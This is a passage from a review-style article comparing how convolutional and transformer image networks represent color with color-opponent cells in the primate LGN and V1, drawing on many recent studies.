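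Removing color altogether also reduces accuracy considerably. VGG-M's error rate nearly doubled to 51.1% on gray images. Rafegas and colleagues also report that its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, rose from 10.1% to 26.4%. The right label was therefore still among the five best guesses for about half of the gray images that the network got wrong. In those cases, the network could have been choosing between similar categories that color would have separated.

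These figures overstate how much the task requires color, because VGG-M was not retrained on gray images. A network trained on gray photographs would probably make fewer errors on them.

### Units that need both a color and a shape

Rafegas and Vanrell proposed in 2017 that a trained classifier represents color at three levels. At one level, it represents regions of a single color by their position on the hue circle. At another, it represents color edges, using a few opponent axes in the early layers. At the third level, units in deeper layers combine color with shape. Their examples are parts of objects (such as car wheels), whole shapes (such as faces), and surroundings (such as blue sky around an object).

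Their "strong entanglement between color and shape" in deeper layers refers to single units that require both. In the paper on VGG-M from the same year, Rafegas and colleagues use "entangled" more loosely, concluding that color is "strongly entangled at all levels" of the network. They base this on the share of color-selective units in each layer and the higher error on gray images. Both results show that color matters throughout the network, but neither shows whether a unit's response to color depends on shape.

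The VGG-M paper also gives a way to look for units that respond to particular objects. It takes the N patches that excite a unit most, counts the number M of ImageNet categories they come from, and computes

class selectivity = (N − M) / (N − 1).

The class selectivity index is 1 if all the patches come from one category and 0 if each comes from a different one. With 100 patches, a score above 0.6 means the patches come from no more than about 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. More than half the units in the fifth layer scored above 0.6, while only about 5% of units in the third layer were quite class-selective. Class selectivity rose with depth, but the share of color-selective units fell.

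Some units seem to score highly on both indexes, judging by the patches that excite them most. The paper describes a red-mushroom unit in the fourth layer and a ladybug unit in the fifth. But high scores on both don't prove that a unit needs both the color and the shape. Ladybugs are nearly always red, so a unit that detects their outline and spots would have red patches and a high color score even if it responded just as strongly to gray photographs of ladybugs. The four-stimulus test would show whether the unit needs both, and so would recoloring its best patch.

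### How a layer arranges its colors

Taylor and Xu studied whole layers rather than single units. According to Flachot, they found that color and shape appeared separate in the first stages of processing, but that higher layers represented them jointly, and the distances between colors in those layers depended on the object's shape.

Units that need both a color and a shape don't necessarily produce this result. Suppose a layer has eight units. Four respond only to disks and four only to bars, and each group has one unit each for red, yellow, green and blue. On its preferred shape, a unit outputs 1 for its preferred hue, 0.5 for the two neighboring hues on the color circle, and 0 for the opposite hue. On the other shape, it outputs 0 for every color. If we remove half the units, only the red and green disk units and the yellow and blue bar units remain. The table gives the distance between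 the layer's outputs for pairs of colors, before and after the removal.

| Pair of colors | Eight units, disks | Eight units, bars | Four units, disks | Four units, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring hues, such as red and yellow | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Red and green | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Yellow and blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each unit in both layers responds only to a particular color on a particular shape. In the eight-unit layer, the distances between the outputs for different colors are the same on disks as on bars, because the disk units and the bar units cover the hues in the same way. In the four-unit layer, red and green disks produce very different outputs, but red and green bars produce identical ones. Across pairs of colors in this layer, the distances on disks and the distances on bars correlate at −1.

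If each unit in a layer adds a response to color and a response to shape, the shape's contribution cancels in the difference between two colors, so the distances between colors can't depend on shape. A layer whose color arrangement changes with shape must therefore contain some units that combine color and shape in another way, and these units must cover different colors for different shapes.

Uneven coverage of color and shape combinations is expected in a classifier trained on photographs. A network that has learned a red-mushroom unit gains little from a blue-mushroom unit, because its training images contain few blue mushrooms. This probably explains both the entangled single units that Rafegas and Vanrell describe and the shape-dependent layers that Taylor and Xu found. Coverage can stay even in early layers, where opponent units respond to any edge or patch of the right color.

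This also limits what a tuning curve can show about a deep unit. Flachot argues that Taylor and Xu's finding has few consequences for the recoloring study, because that study tested each deep unit with its own preferred shape. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but the preference for blue or orange applies to a unit's best patch, and the unit might respond differently to colors on another object.

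### Color categories

Color can also have a stable organization within a deep layer. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, by de Vries and colleagues (2022), replaced the output layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, with a new one that sorted colored words by hue. The study trained this layer on 4 to 9 narrow bands of hue, then tested it on the whole color circle. If the network had represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders between classes should have moved whenever the training bands moved. Most borders stayed roughly in place, and they divided the circle into about seven categories. Ten people who matched colors in a similar experiment placed their borders in largely the same positions. The same architecture, trained on the same ImageNet photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, didn't match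 the human divisions as closely. This suggests that learning to recognize objects contributed to the categories. The test used only colored words, so it doesn't show whether the borders would stay the same on other shapes.

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, traced color categories through the layers of two architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the non-convolutional ViT-B32. One version of each was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. For each of six layers, Akbarinia trained a linear classifier to pick the odd one out of four images that differed only in the color of a shape.

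In the test, two of the four images had the same test color, and the other two had typical colors from two categories, such as red and orange. The classifier picked the odd one out, and the category color it didn't pick counted as the match for the test color. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight categories and for 2,904 shapes.

No network showed human-like categories in its first layer. Agreement with human categories peaked in the middle layers, never in the final one, and fell in deeper layers, though less steeply in the CLIP networks. This is consistent with the stable borders in ResNet-18's last layer, since borders can be stable without falling where human ones do. These results suggest that studying only the last layer would miss the point at which a network's categories are most human-like.

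The effect is less impressive for the convolutional classifier, because the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched 68% of the human labels, the same share as a simple rule that assigned each color to the nearest category example in RGB. Akbarinia replies that the RGB rule did much worse than the networks when only confident answers counted. The CLIP networks matched up to 89% with their image layers alone, which suggests that training with captions makes color categories more like those of humans.

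Akbarinia also tested 24 copies of ResNet-50, each trained on a different visual task with the same 4 million photographs, mostly of indoor scenes. The best network matched 82% of the human labels and the worst 16%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. Networks that classified objects or scenes developed human-like color categories, as did many that estimated depth or other three-dimensional properties, but networks trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as finding edges, didn't. Object recognition is therefore one of several tasks that can produce such categories, and the architecture alone isn't enough to produce them.

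### Color in encoders studied in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newest evidence comes from image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Many of them are Vision Transformers, which aren't convolutional. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. Its early layers aren't limited to small regions, so color and shape could appear in quite a different order than in a convolutional network.

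*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared four Vision Transformers with the convolutional ResNet-50. It automatically labeled each unit with the English word that best fits the images that excite it most, and kept only the units whose word fitted better than average for their layer. In all four transformers, color words were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In one of them, 19 first-layer units were labeled "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals were most common later. ResNet-50 showed the same general trend.

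This decline in color words is consistent with Flachot and Gegenfurtner's finding that sensitivity to color peaks in the last convolutional layer, because each unit's label is only the single word that fits it best. A unit that responds to yellow lemons and hardly at all to gray ones will be labeled "lemon" and counted as an object unit. The decline therefore shows that fewer deep units respond to color regardless of the object, but it gives little information about how many need a particular object in a particular color.

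The share of color units in late layers also depends on the task. It rose when Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to classify microscope images of blood cells, and also in networks retrained to identify 200 bird species.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, measured color selectivity in a convolutional version of CLIP, using the index that compares a unit's best ImageNet patches with their gray copies. Color-selective units were distributed across the layers much as in object classifiers, but their share was somewhat lower. Their preferred hues followed the distribution of hues in ImageNet with a correlation of 0.965, partly because all the patches came from ImageNet.

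Arias and colleagues then showed the network images of color names, each printed in a second color on a background of a third. Many units in the shallower layers responded to achromatic patterns, and many others to particular colors. Units that responded to a particular written color name, whatever its print color, became more common with depth. A smaller group responded to a single color whether it appeared as the word, the print color or the background. These "multimodal" color units appeared in shallower layers, whereas earlier studies had found multimodal units only in deep layers, for more complex concepts.

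The evidence for the multimodal units is somewhat indirect. Each test image shows three different colors in the three roles, so red can appear in only one role per image. If a unit favors red in all three roles, the images that activate it most will be split among those roles, and its preference for each will look weaker than a specialized unit's.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven Vision Transformer encoders and no convolutional ones. For each encoder, they computed the distances between its outputs for every pair of 330 standard color samples, then correlated these with distances from a model of how people name colors. That model is based on a survey of 2,496 people and lets a color belong partly to several categories, such as red and dark red.

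In nine of the eleven encoders, agreement with human color structure was lower at the output than in the early layers. In encoders trained to match images with captions, agreement started high and declined steadily. It declined similarly in DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions. Of the two encoders trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the larger one's agreement dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while the smaller one's partly recovered.

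The exceptions were two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. They had the highest agreement at nearly every depth, and their agreement didn't fall toward the output. Igali and Shamoi suggest that rebuilding pixels requires a network to keep low-level detail such as color, but the encoders also differed in their training data and other settings, so training for reconstruction may not be the only reason.

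They also presented each color as both a flat patch and a shaded sphere, which is relevant to whether the arrangement of colors depends on shape. The table gives the correlation with the human model for five of the encoders.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Flat patches | Shaded spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | fill in hidden parts of images | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | classify ImageNet photographs | 0.57 | 0.56 |
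| ViT-L | classify ImageNet photographs | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2-base | represent images without labels | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| CLIP-B | match images with captions | 0.40 | 0.56 |

If an encoder arranged colors identically on patches and spheres, its correlation with the human model would be the same for both, because the human model doesn't change. CLIP-B's correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.56, so its arrangement must depend on the form. MAE-large's two scores are nearly equal, which is consistent with a fixed arrangement but doesn't prove one, since two different arrangements can match the human model equally well. Shading also changes the colors, so shape isn't the only difference between the two forms.

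Igali and Shamoi trained simple classifiers on each encoder's output for photographs to predict the color of the main object and the color of the background. Accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background with the encoders trained with captions, but the difference was 2 points or less with the masked autoencoders. Training with captions therefore seems to favor the color of objects, while training to fill in missing pixels seems to preserve color across the whole picture.

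In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 convolutional and transformer encoders but didn't compare layers. Around each of 18 reference colors, they sampled 250 colors that people can't distinguish from it and 250 that they can. They then measured how much the 250 colors closest to the reference in the encoder's output overlapped with the 250 that people can't distinguish. The best score was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the old convolutional VGG-16 was competitive with much larger recent transformers.

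These scores may be useful for ranking encoders, but they are weak evidence about how closely any encoder matches human vision. By the formula in the paper, 250 colors picked at random would share about 125 with the human set, out of 375 in the two sets combined, and score about 0.33. All the encoders would then be worse than chance, which is implausible for networks whose outputs change smoothly with color.

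The color information in a deep layer need not come from the pixels. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested five transformer encoders, none of them convolutional, on photographs of 708 kinds of objects that have a usual color, such as yellow bananas. They trained a linear classifier to predict that usual color from each layer's output and tested it only on kinds of objects absent from its training data.

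The best layer of the base-size DINOv2 gave the right color for 77% of the objects in color photographs and 44% in gray photographs with the brightness also evened out. Always guessing the most common color would have been right 14% of the time. Object identity was also harder to read from the gray photographs, but it remained readable and generally became easier to read in deeper layers.

To check that no trace of the real color had survived, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of objects in the wrong colors, such as a blue strawberry. Once the photographs were converted to gray, the classifier could recover the object's usual color but not the false one. In the later layers of four of the encoders, a second classifier identified the object, and the predicted color matched that object's usual color about 55% to 65% of the time, even when the identification was wrong. Much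 of the color information in these layers is therefore tied to the object's identity. Experimenters who can decode color from a deep layer need recolored or gray images to tell whether the network is responding to the color in the picture or to the object's usual color.

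## Comparison with color-opponent cells in primates

The best-studied part of the primate color pathway runs from the eye to the first visual area of the cortex, so it is natural to compare it with a network's early layers. Physiologists have recorded from single cells along this pathway since the 1950s, mostly in macaque monkeys, whose color vision is close to that of humans.

### From the cones to the thalamus

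The retina has three types of cone cell, called L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. According to *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway* (Lennie and Movshon, 2005), S cones make up about 8% of the total and are missing from the very center of gaze. L cones outnumber M cones by about two to one in the average person, but the ratio varies at least fourfold between people without affecting their color vision. L and M cones lie in no regular order, so clusters of a single type are common.

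Cone signals travel through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, and most then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1). Color opponency probably begins in the bipolar cells, but the early recordings came from the LGN, which is easier to reach. Russell De Valois and other physiologists found cells there that were tuned to red–green differences, others tuned to blue–yellow differences, and others that responded to a broad range of wavelengths. The red–green and blue–yellow classes were not sharply separate in this early work.

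*Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque* (1984) used a cleaner method. If a cell computes a weighted sum of cone signals, an experimenter can swap one light for another that gives the same sum without changing the response. For example, the yellow–blue unit in the first section gives 0.6 to both red and green. The experimenter can work out the cell's weights, apart from their overall size, from the swaps that have no effect. Lennie and Movshon report that, in measurements of this kind, the LGN's color cells fall into two distinct groups. One compares L cones with M cones, and the other has strong input from S cones, usually opposed to L and M together.

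The two groups also occupy different places in the LGN. Parvocellular cells, in the upper four of its six layers, carry the L–M signal. Koniocellular cells, between the layers, carry most of the S signal. Magnocellular cells, in the lower two layers, respond to fast changes and only weakly to color. These facts come from animals, but *Effects of eye closure on the spiking activity* (Self, Vilela-Filho and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the LGN of two people having electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. One patient viewed colored checkerboards. Red excited one cell and green inhibited it, and another cell had the opposite preference. No cell responded differently to blue and yellow, which fits the small share of blue–yellow cells in monkeys, but the sample was too small to say much about proportions.

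Some of the L–M opponency may come from chance wiring. Near the center of gaze, the middle of a parvocellular cell's receptive field gets most of its input from a single cone. Suppose that cone is an L cone with a weight of 1, and the surround draws on all nearby cones with a total weight of −1. With two L cones for every M cone, the surround's weights are −2/3 on L and −1/3 on M. For a uniform light, the cell's net weights are 1/3 on L and −1/3 on M. The cell is balanced and opponent even though its surround isn't selective for cone type. Lennie and Movshon describe mixed evidence on whether real surrounds are selective.

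The same cell gives 1 to a small white spot on its center, 0 to uniform white, and 1/3 to a uniform light that raises only the L signal by the same amount. It therefore responds to light and dark when the pattern is fine and to color when the pattern is coarse. Filter E is ambiguous in the same way.

### Why the cone axes are not red–green and blue–yellow

The LGN cells called "red–green" and "blue–yellow" don't signal the colors people see as pure opposites. *Tuning of cortical color mechanisms revealed using steady-state visually evoked potentials* (Rozman, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the L–M axis as running from teal to red and the S axis from violet to lime. *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* credits Krauskopf and colleagues (1982) with observing that the ends of these axes don't line up with the unique hues, the red, green, blue and yellow that seem to contain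 no trace of another hue.

Unique yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish, so a true red–green channel should not respond to it. In a plane with the L–M signal on the horizontal axis and the S signal on the vertical axis, unique yellow lies at about 310 degrees, according to *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*. The L–M signal at that angle is cos 310° ≈ 0.64 and the S signal is sin 310° ≈ −0.77. An L–M cell thus responds to this yellow nearly two-thirds as much as it would to an equally strong color on its own axis.

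A later cell could correct this by computing 0.77 × (L–M signal) + 0.64 × (S signal), which is zero for unique yellow. Any such sum is also zero for the exactly opposite color, but unique blue is slightly different from that color. Later work summarized in *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* suggests that the line from one unique hue to its partner bends where it passes through white. A single weighted sum therefore can't be zero for both unique yellow and unique blue.

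Researchers don't yet know how the brain gets from the cone axes to the colors people see, and some doubt that the unique hues are special. Hue seems to change faster around yellow than elsewhere on the hue circle, which Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, cite as evidence that the two cone axes alone can't account for color perception. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* reports the same unevenness in electrical signals from early visual cortex, so the transformation from cone axes to perceived colors may begin soon after the signals leave the LGN.

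### Color cells in V1

In V1, strong color opponency is much rarer than in the LGN. Lennie and Movshon estimate that perhaps 10% of V1 cells are highly sensitive to color. These cells generally respond poorly to achromatic patterns, have no preferred orientation, and respond best to coarse patterns or uniform fields. In these respects they closely resemble filter B. Most other V1 cells respond best to achromatic patterns.

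Many cells have some sensitivity to color. *The spatial transformation of color in the primary visual cortex* (2001) compared responses to achromatic patterns with responses to color patterns of uniform luminance. It sorted the cells into luminance cells, a few color cells, and color-luminance cells, which respond strongly to both kinds of pattern. Most of the color-luminance cells preferred patterns of a particular fineness and were about equally selective for fineness in color and in gray. Such a cell can locate a color boundary, which a cell like B can't do.

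Lennie and Movshon are less sure that the weaker color responses matter for vision. A V1 cell that takes input from every cone in its receptive field will often, by chance, have more L cones on one side than on the other, and so will respond to some color patterns. They propose stability of color tuning as a test. The tuning of weakly opponent cells changed substantially with the size and contrast of the stimulus, while that of strongly opponent cells didn't change. Unstable tuning is a poor basis for color vision, so some of the color-luminance cells may be sensitive to color only as a side effect of how the cones happen to be arranged.

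Researchers have disagreed longest about double-opponent cells. Hubel and Wiesel first described V1 cells that responded to a small colored patch but not to a large one. The center-surround version of Filter C would respond this way, but so would a single-opponent cell suppressed by the part of a large stimulus that falls outside its receptive field. Conway and colleagues later found that most of the red–green cells they sampled had the complementary arrangement of cone inputs that a true double-opponent cell needs, but Johnson and colleagues challenged the method and found the arrangement to be very rare.

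More recent experiments support the existence of double-opponent cells and show how they combine their inputs. De and colleagues recorded from 98 V1 cells in two macaques, all with at least two regions that differed in their preferred light. They customized a two-part stimulus for each cell and searched for combinations of the two parts that produced the same firing rate. If a cell adds the two signals, as C does, these combinations lie on a straight line, so that a little more blue on the left makes up for a little less yellow on the right. If the cell rectifies each signal before adding them, the line bends.

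De and colleagues classified 25 of the cells as double-opponent, and 19 of these opposed L and M cones. Another 26 were simple cells, the standard V1 edge detectors, which here compared light with dark. The double-opponent cells were about as linear as the simple cells. On an index where zero means that a straight line and a curve predict the responses equally well, the median was 0.10 for double-opponent cells and −0.01 for simple cells, which was not a significant difference. The median for the remaining 47 cells was 0.28. Other studies would probably have called some of these cells double-opponent, and De and colleagues suspect that some form a continuum with the double-opponent group. The counts are a poor guide to how common each type is in V1, because the study skipped cells without at least two distinct regions.

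In humans, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Chromatic Evoked Potentials produced by single-opponent and double-opponent cells in human V1* (Nunez, Gordon and Shapley, 2026), 16 people viewed red–green checkerboards while scalp electrodes measured the response of V1. A fast signal, peaking at about 80 milliseconds, appeared only for uniform fields and coarse checks. A later signal, at 120 to 150 milliseconds, was strongest for checks of intermediate size. These patterns match those expected of single-opponent and double-opponent cells, respectively, but the link is an inference because scalp electrodes can't isolate cells.

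### Comparing the pathway with the networks

The table summarizes how well each feature matches.

| Feature | Primates | Convolutional classifiers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one cone signal at each position | three color channels at every pixel | partial |
| Opposed colors | teal–red and violet–lime in the LGN, more varied in V1 | mainly orange–azure and green–magenta in AlexNet's first layer | partial |
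| Single- and double-opponent types | both in V1 | both in early layers | close |
| Order of stages | single-opponent, then double-opponent | the same only with small first-layer kernels | partial |
| Color and luminance | shared by many cells | mostly separate in AlexNet's first layer | partial |
| Preferred hues with depth | spread out | narrow | absent |

Primate vision and image classifiers both start with three strongly correlated signals, which their opponent units compare by subtraction, but the correlations differ in strength. The standard deviations along the three main axes have a ratio of 47 to 9.8 to 1 in Ruderman and colleagues' simulated cone signals and about 7 to 2 to 1 in ImageNet's pixels. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of scene and use different scales, but the weakest color axis is clearly much fainter, relative to the strongest axis,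 for the eye than for a network.

A first-layer kernel has a red, a green and a blue weight at every position, so training can set its spatial pattern and color direction independently. A retinal cell has only one cone at each position, and the type of that cone is largely random. Lennie and Movshon point out that such a cell can control its spatial weights precisely only by giving up some control over its color weights. Filter C would therefore be hard to build from a few neighboring cones, but a first-layer RGB kernel can have its weights.

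AlexNet's two color axes, orange-azure and green-magenta, are roughly perpendicular, as are the two cone axes of the LGN, red-teal and lime-violet. On the RGB hue circle, however, the red-teal axis lies about 30 degrees from orange-azure, and lime-violet lies about 30 degrees from green-magenta. Two pairs of perpendicular axes can differ by at most 45 degrees, and randomly chosen pairs would differ by 22.5 degrees on average. Color names are only a rough guide to angles, but AlexNet resembles the LGN in having two roughly perpendicular axes, not in having the same two.

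The match with V1 is better. Tellez, Bartolo and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1*, showed colored disks to macaques and recorded from 595 neurons that cover the center of gaze. The disks were larger than the receptive fields, so the test favored single-opponent cells. Of the 110 neurons tuned to color, 107 had a single preferred hue, and these hues clustered strongly along the blue–orange axis and at green. Blue, orange and green are three of the four ends of AlexNet's axes. A linear model of each neuron's receptive field explained 61% of the variance in its responses to the disks on average, so these cells only partly resemble first-layer units, whose pre-activations are exactly linear.

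Networks and primates also differ in how evenly they represent the two signs of an opponent signal. The Gabor filters in InceptionV1 almost always come with a sign-reversed partner. The L–M cells of the LGN also have complementary forms, but its S cells are less balanced. Cells that S cones inhibit are rare and less sensitive than the fairly common cells that S cones excite, and many of the inhibited cells oppose S and M cones together to L cones.

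**Single- and double-opponent types.** C is a good model of the double-opponent cells that De and colleagues recorded, which were close to linear and nearly separable. B models the strongly color-sensitive V1 cells equally well. The proportions of each type are much harder to compare, because physiologists disagree about how common double-opponent cells are, and the criteria for networks vary at least as much.

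De and colleagues describe V1 as the first stage in the primate visual system with double-opponent cells, so the single-opponent cells of the retina and LGN come first. The VGG networks followed this order, but AlexNet and InceptionV1 didn't. VGG's order seems to come from its small kernels, whereas the primate order may have more to do with the cone mosaic and the limited number of fibers in the optic nerve.

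In the networks with a narrow early layer that Harris and colleagues trained, nearly all the units in the narrowest layers were opponent, and most units in the next layer weren't. Similarly, obvious opponency is common in the primate LGN and rare in V1. Part of the drop in the networks could be an artifact of the ReLU, which can hide inhibition by setting negative values to zero. A neuron that hardly fires at rest would hide inhibition in the same way. But *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many V1 neurons in macaques fire at an elevated baseline and that one visual feature raises their activity while another lowers it. Inhibition should be visible in such neurons, so the artifact probably explains less of the drop in V1.

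At the extremes of color selectivity, units in convolutional classifiers look very similar to primate cells. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* describes a version of AlexNet with two separate streams, in which one first-layer kernel responds best to uniform red and has a color index of 0.99 and an orientation index of 0.03. A kernel in the other stream has a color index of 0.001 and an orientation index of 0.77. Lennie and Movshon's strongly color-sensitive cells, which lack orientation tuning, closely match the red kernel. Color signals also operate at coarser spatial scales than luminance signals in both the two-stream AlexNet and the part of V1 that covers the center of gaze, as Bartsch finds for V1 in *Exploring Neural Representations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Through Data-Driven Models*.

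Primates differ from the classifiers in having many cells that fall between a color blob and an achromatic Gabor filter. Parvocellular cells, for example, carry color and fine achromatic detail in the same signal. A survey of more than 4,000 macaque neurons, covered in Science News' *Vision cells can pull double duty in the brain*, found many that responded to both color and orientation. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Joint representation of color and orientation in human V1*, found that about 20% of more than 600 human V1 neurons were tuned to both, and that the color of a stimulus could change a neuron's orientation tuning. Filters A to D can't produce this second effect, because it requires a cell that isn't separable.

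The clearest mismatch between the networks and primates is in how preferred hues change with depth. LGN cells fall into two groups by hue preference. Preferences in V1 are more dispersed, which needs only weighted sums of the two LGN signals. Rozman and colleagues found signs of the same dispersion in humans. They showed people checkerboards whose odd and even squares flickered at different rates, and measured a brain signal at the sum of the two rates, which is thought to reflect how far the same neurons process both sets of squares. The signal fell off with the difference in hue in much the same way for colors on the cone axes and colors between them, as expected if the cortex has cells tuned to the colors in between. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study describes anatomical embodiment of color sensations in the brain* (2020), recordings in macaques show that hue coverage becomes steadily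 more even from V1 through V2 to a later area, V4.

In the classifiers studied by Flachot and Gegenfurtner, the range of preferred hues narrowed to mostly blue and orange, the opposite of the trend in primates. Some of the difference could come from the tests, since physiologists usually choose hues evenly spaced around a circle instead of starting from photographs. A classifier also needs only the hues that help separate its categories, while a person may need to compare or describe any color.

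### Simple cells, complex cells and a direct test

Most of these comparisons pair network results from one laboratory with monkey results from another. Bun and Horwitz compared one well-defined class of unit with its counterpart in V1. The class comes from an old distinction between two types of V1 cell.

A sinusoidal grating is a pattern of smooth stripes, and its phase is the position of the stripes. Light excites a simple cell in some regions of its receptive field and inhibits it in others, so the cell responds when the light stripes fall on the excitatory regions and stops when the grating shifts by half a cycle. A complex cell responds to stripes of its preferred orientation wherever they fall. In the classical energy model, a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart. If the filters give cos φ and sin φ for a grating of phase φ, the sum is cos²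 φ + sin² φ = 1 at every phase. Lian, Almasi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, note that only some complex cells fit this model and that the others vary in how sensitive they are to phase.

A convolutional network can respond roughly the same to stripes at any phase φ without squaring. Four first-layer units with the same stripes, each shifted by a further quarter cycle, output max(0, cos φ), max(0, sin φ), max(0, −cos φ) and max(0, −sin φ) after the ReLU. A second-layer unit that adds them gives |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between 1 and 1.41. InceptionV1's complex Gabor units work in roughly this way.

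The second-layer unit's response to color depends on which first-layer units it adds. In the table below, each set of four contributes 1 when its own kind of grating is present, ignoring the small variation with phase.

| First-layer units added | Gray grating | Blue–yellow grating of even lightness | Both gratings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achromatic, like A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double-opponent, like C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
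| Both kinds | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Bun and Horwitz (2023), in *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, examined networks trained to recognize objects in natural images and selected the second-layer units whose responses didn't depend on a grating's phase. Some of these units were tuned to a nonlinear combination of color and luminance, others to luminance alone, and very few to color alone. They then reviewed the literature on V1 and concluded that its complex cells have a similar distribution. De and colleagues also report that complex cells insensitive to color are common in V1, while those insensitive to luminance are "exceedingly rare, if present".

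Convolutional classifiers and primate visual systems both have opponent units, but it is more informative that both have few units that add only double-opponent inputs. A convolutional layer can form such units, so their rarity must come from training. One possible explanation is that first layers contain few striped color kernels to add, since many color kernels respond best to uniform areas.

Bun and Horwitz favor the other explanation, that units that ignore the direction of a color step would be of little use. Lighting can reverse which side of an object's edge is lighter. For example, a red apple may be lighter than the leaves behind it in sunlight and darker in shade, but the red stays on the apple's side. Ignoring the direction of the luminance step therefore helps a unit find the apple's outline, but ignoring the direction of the color step discards reliable information. Bun and Horwitz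 suggest that a representation of this kind would be redundant with others.

The wiring may be similar too. De and colleagues conjecture that some V1 complex cells take input from both simple and double-opponent cells, the arrangement in the last row of the table. This would explain why color-sensitive complex cells prefer the same orientation whatever the color of the stripes. De and colleagues also mention two alternatives, in which the color signal comes from double-opponent cells alone or directly from the LGN.

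The test compares only the proportions of broad types, not the tuning of individual cells, and its V1 data come from published studies with their own stimuli and selection rules. Both papers cited here for the missing type in V1 share an author, Horwitz, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Does the resemblance have a shared cause?

Many researchers are interested in the resemblance because it might help explain why primates have color-opponent cells. Networks and primates receive similar images, and both have to recognize objects. If they share little else and still develop the same kinds of unit, the images and the task are the likely reason. Networks would then be useful for explaining the brain, because an experimenter can change a network's training images or task and see which units disappear, which is hardly possible with a monkey.

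Some evidence links color opponency to the colors in images. Lennie and Movshon report that the two color groups and the achromatic signal in the lateral geniculate nucleus come close to the most efficient way of representing the colors of natural scenes. In the networks that Harris and colleagues trained, preferred hues shifted with the hues of the training images, and most hue-opponent units disappeared when color became unreliable.

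The argument based on the task is weaker. Chowers and Weiss found that first layers partly decorrelate their input even when the labels are random, so that step doesn't require object recognition. In primates, the chance wiring of parvocellular cells can produce opponency without any benefit to the animal. Lennie and Movshon add that separate L and M cones probably evolved recently, so the comparison between them was likely added to existing machinery for spatial vision. A network trained from scratch on color photographs doesn't start with such machinery.

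The two systems may also share more than images and a task, because the training data already reflect some properties of human vision. Cameras process a photograph's colors to look right to people, and the red, green and blue of an image file suit screens made for human eyes. Training on simulated cone responses computed from calibrated photographs, as Belsten and colleagues did for their sparse-coding model, would remove much of this problem.

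Loose criteria for color opponency make network units look more like primate cells than they are. With a gray baseline, a network's first layer is almost guaranteed to contain units that count as opponent. Bun and Horwitz's result is better evidence because it could easily have come out differently.

The design differences between convolutional classifiers and the primate visual system matter most for conclusions about mechanisms. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every image position, while each retinal cell samples its own irregular patch of cones. The color tuning of V1 cells also depends on stimulus contrast and changes after exposure to strong color contrast. A first-layer unit in an ordinary trained classifier has fixed weights, so its preferred color direction does not change.

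Defenders of networks as models of color vision consider some of these complaints outdated. *A deep new look at color* (2023) replies to a critique by Bowers and colleagues, who doubt that deep networks are good models of human vision. It argues that the critique misrepresents what is known about color perception and what kind of model the field needs, and that it faults networks for shortcomings researchers are already resolving. That is a fair answer to objections about image formats or missing adaptation, since a better model could address both.

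Networks with quite different color codes classify about equally well. Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 35 AlexNets varied in how strictly they separated color from luminance, but hardly at all in accuracy. Harris's ResNet-50 networks lost only a little accuracy when every color signal had to pass through a single early channel that wasn't hue-opponent. If object recognition works about equally well with such different codes, it can't be the whole reason primates have the code they do.
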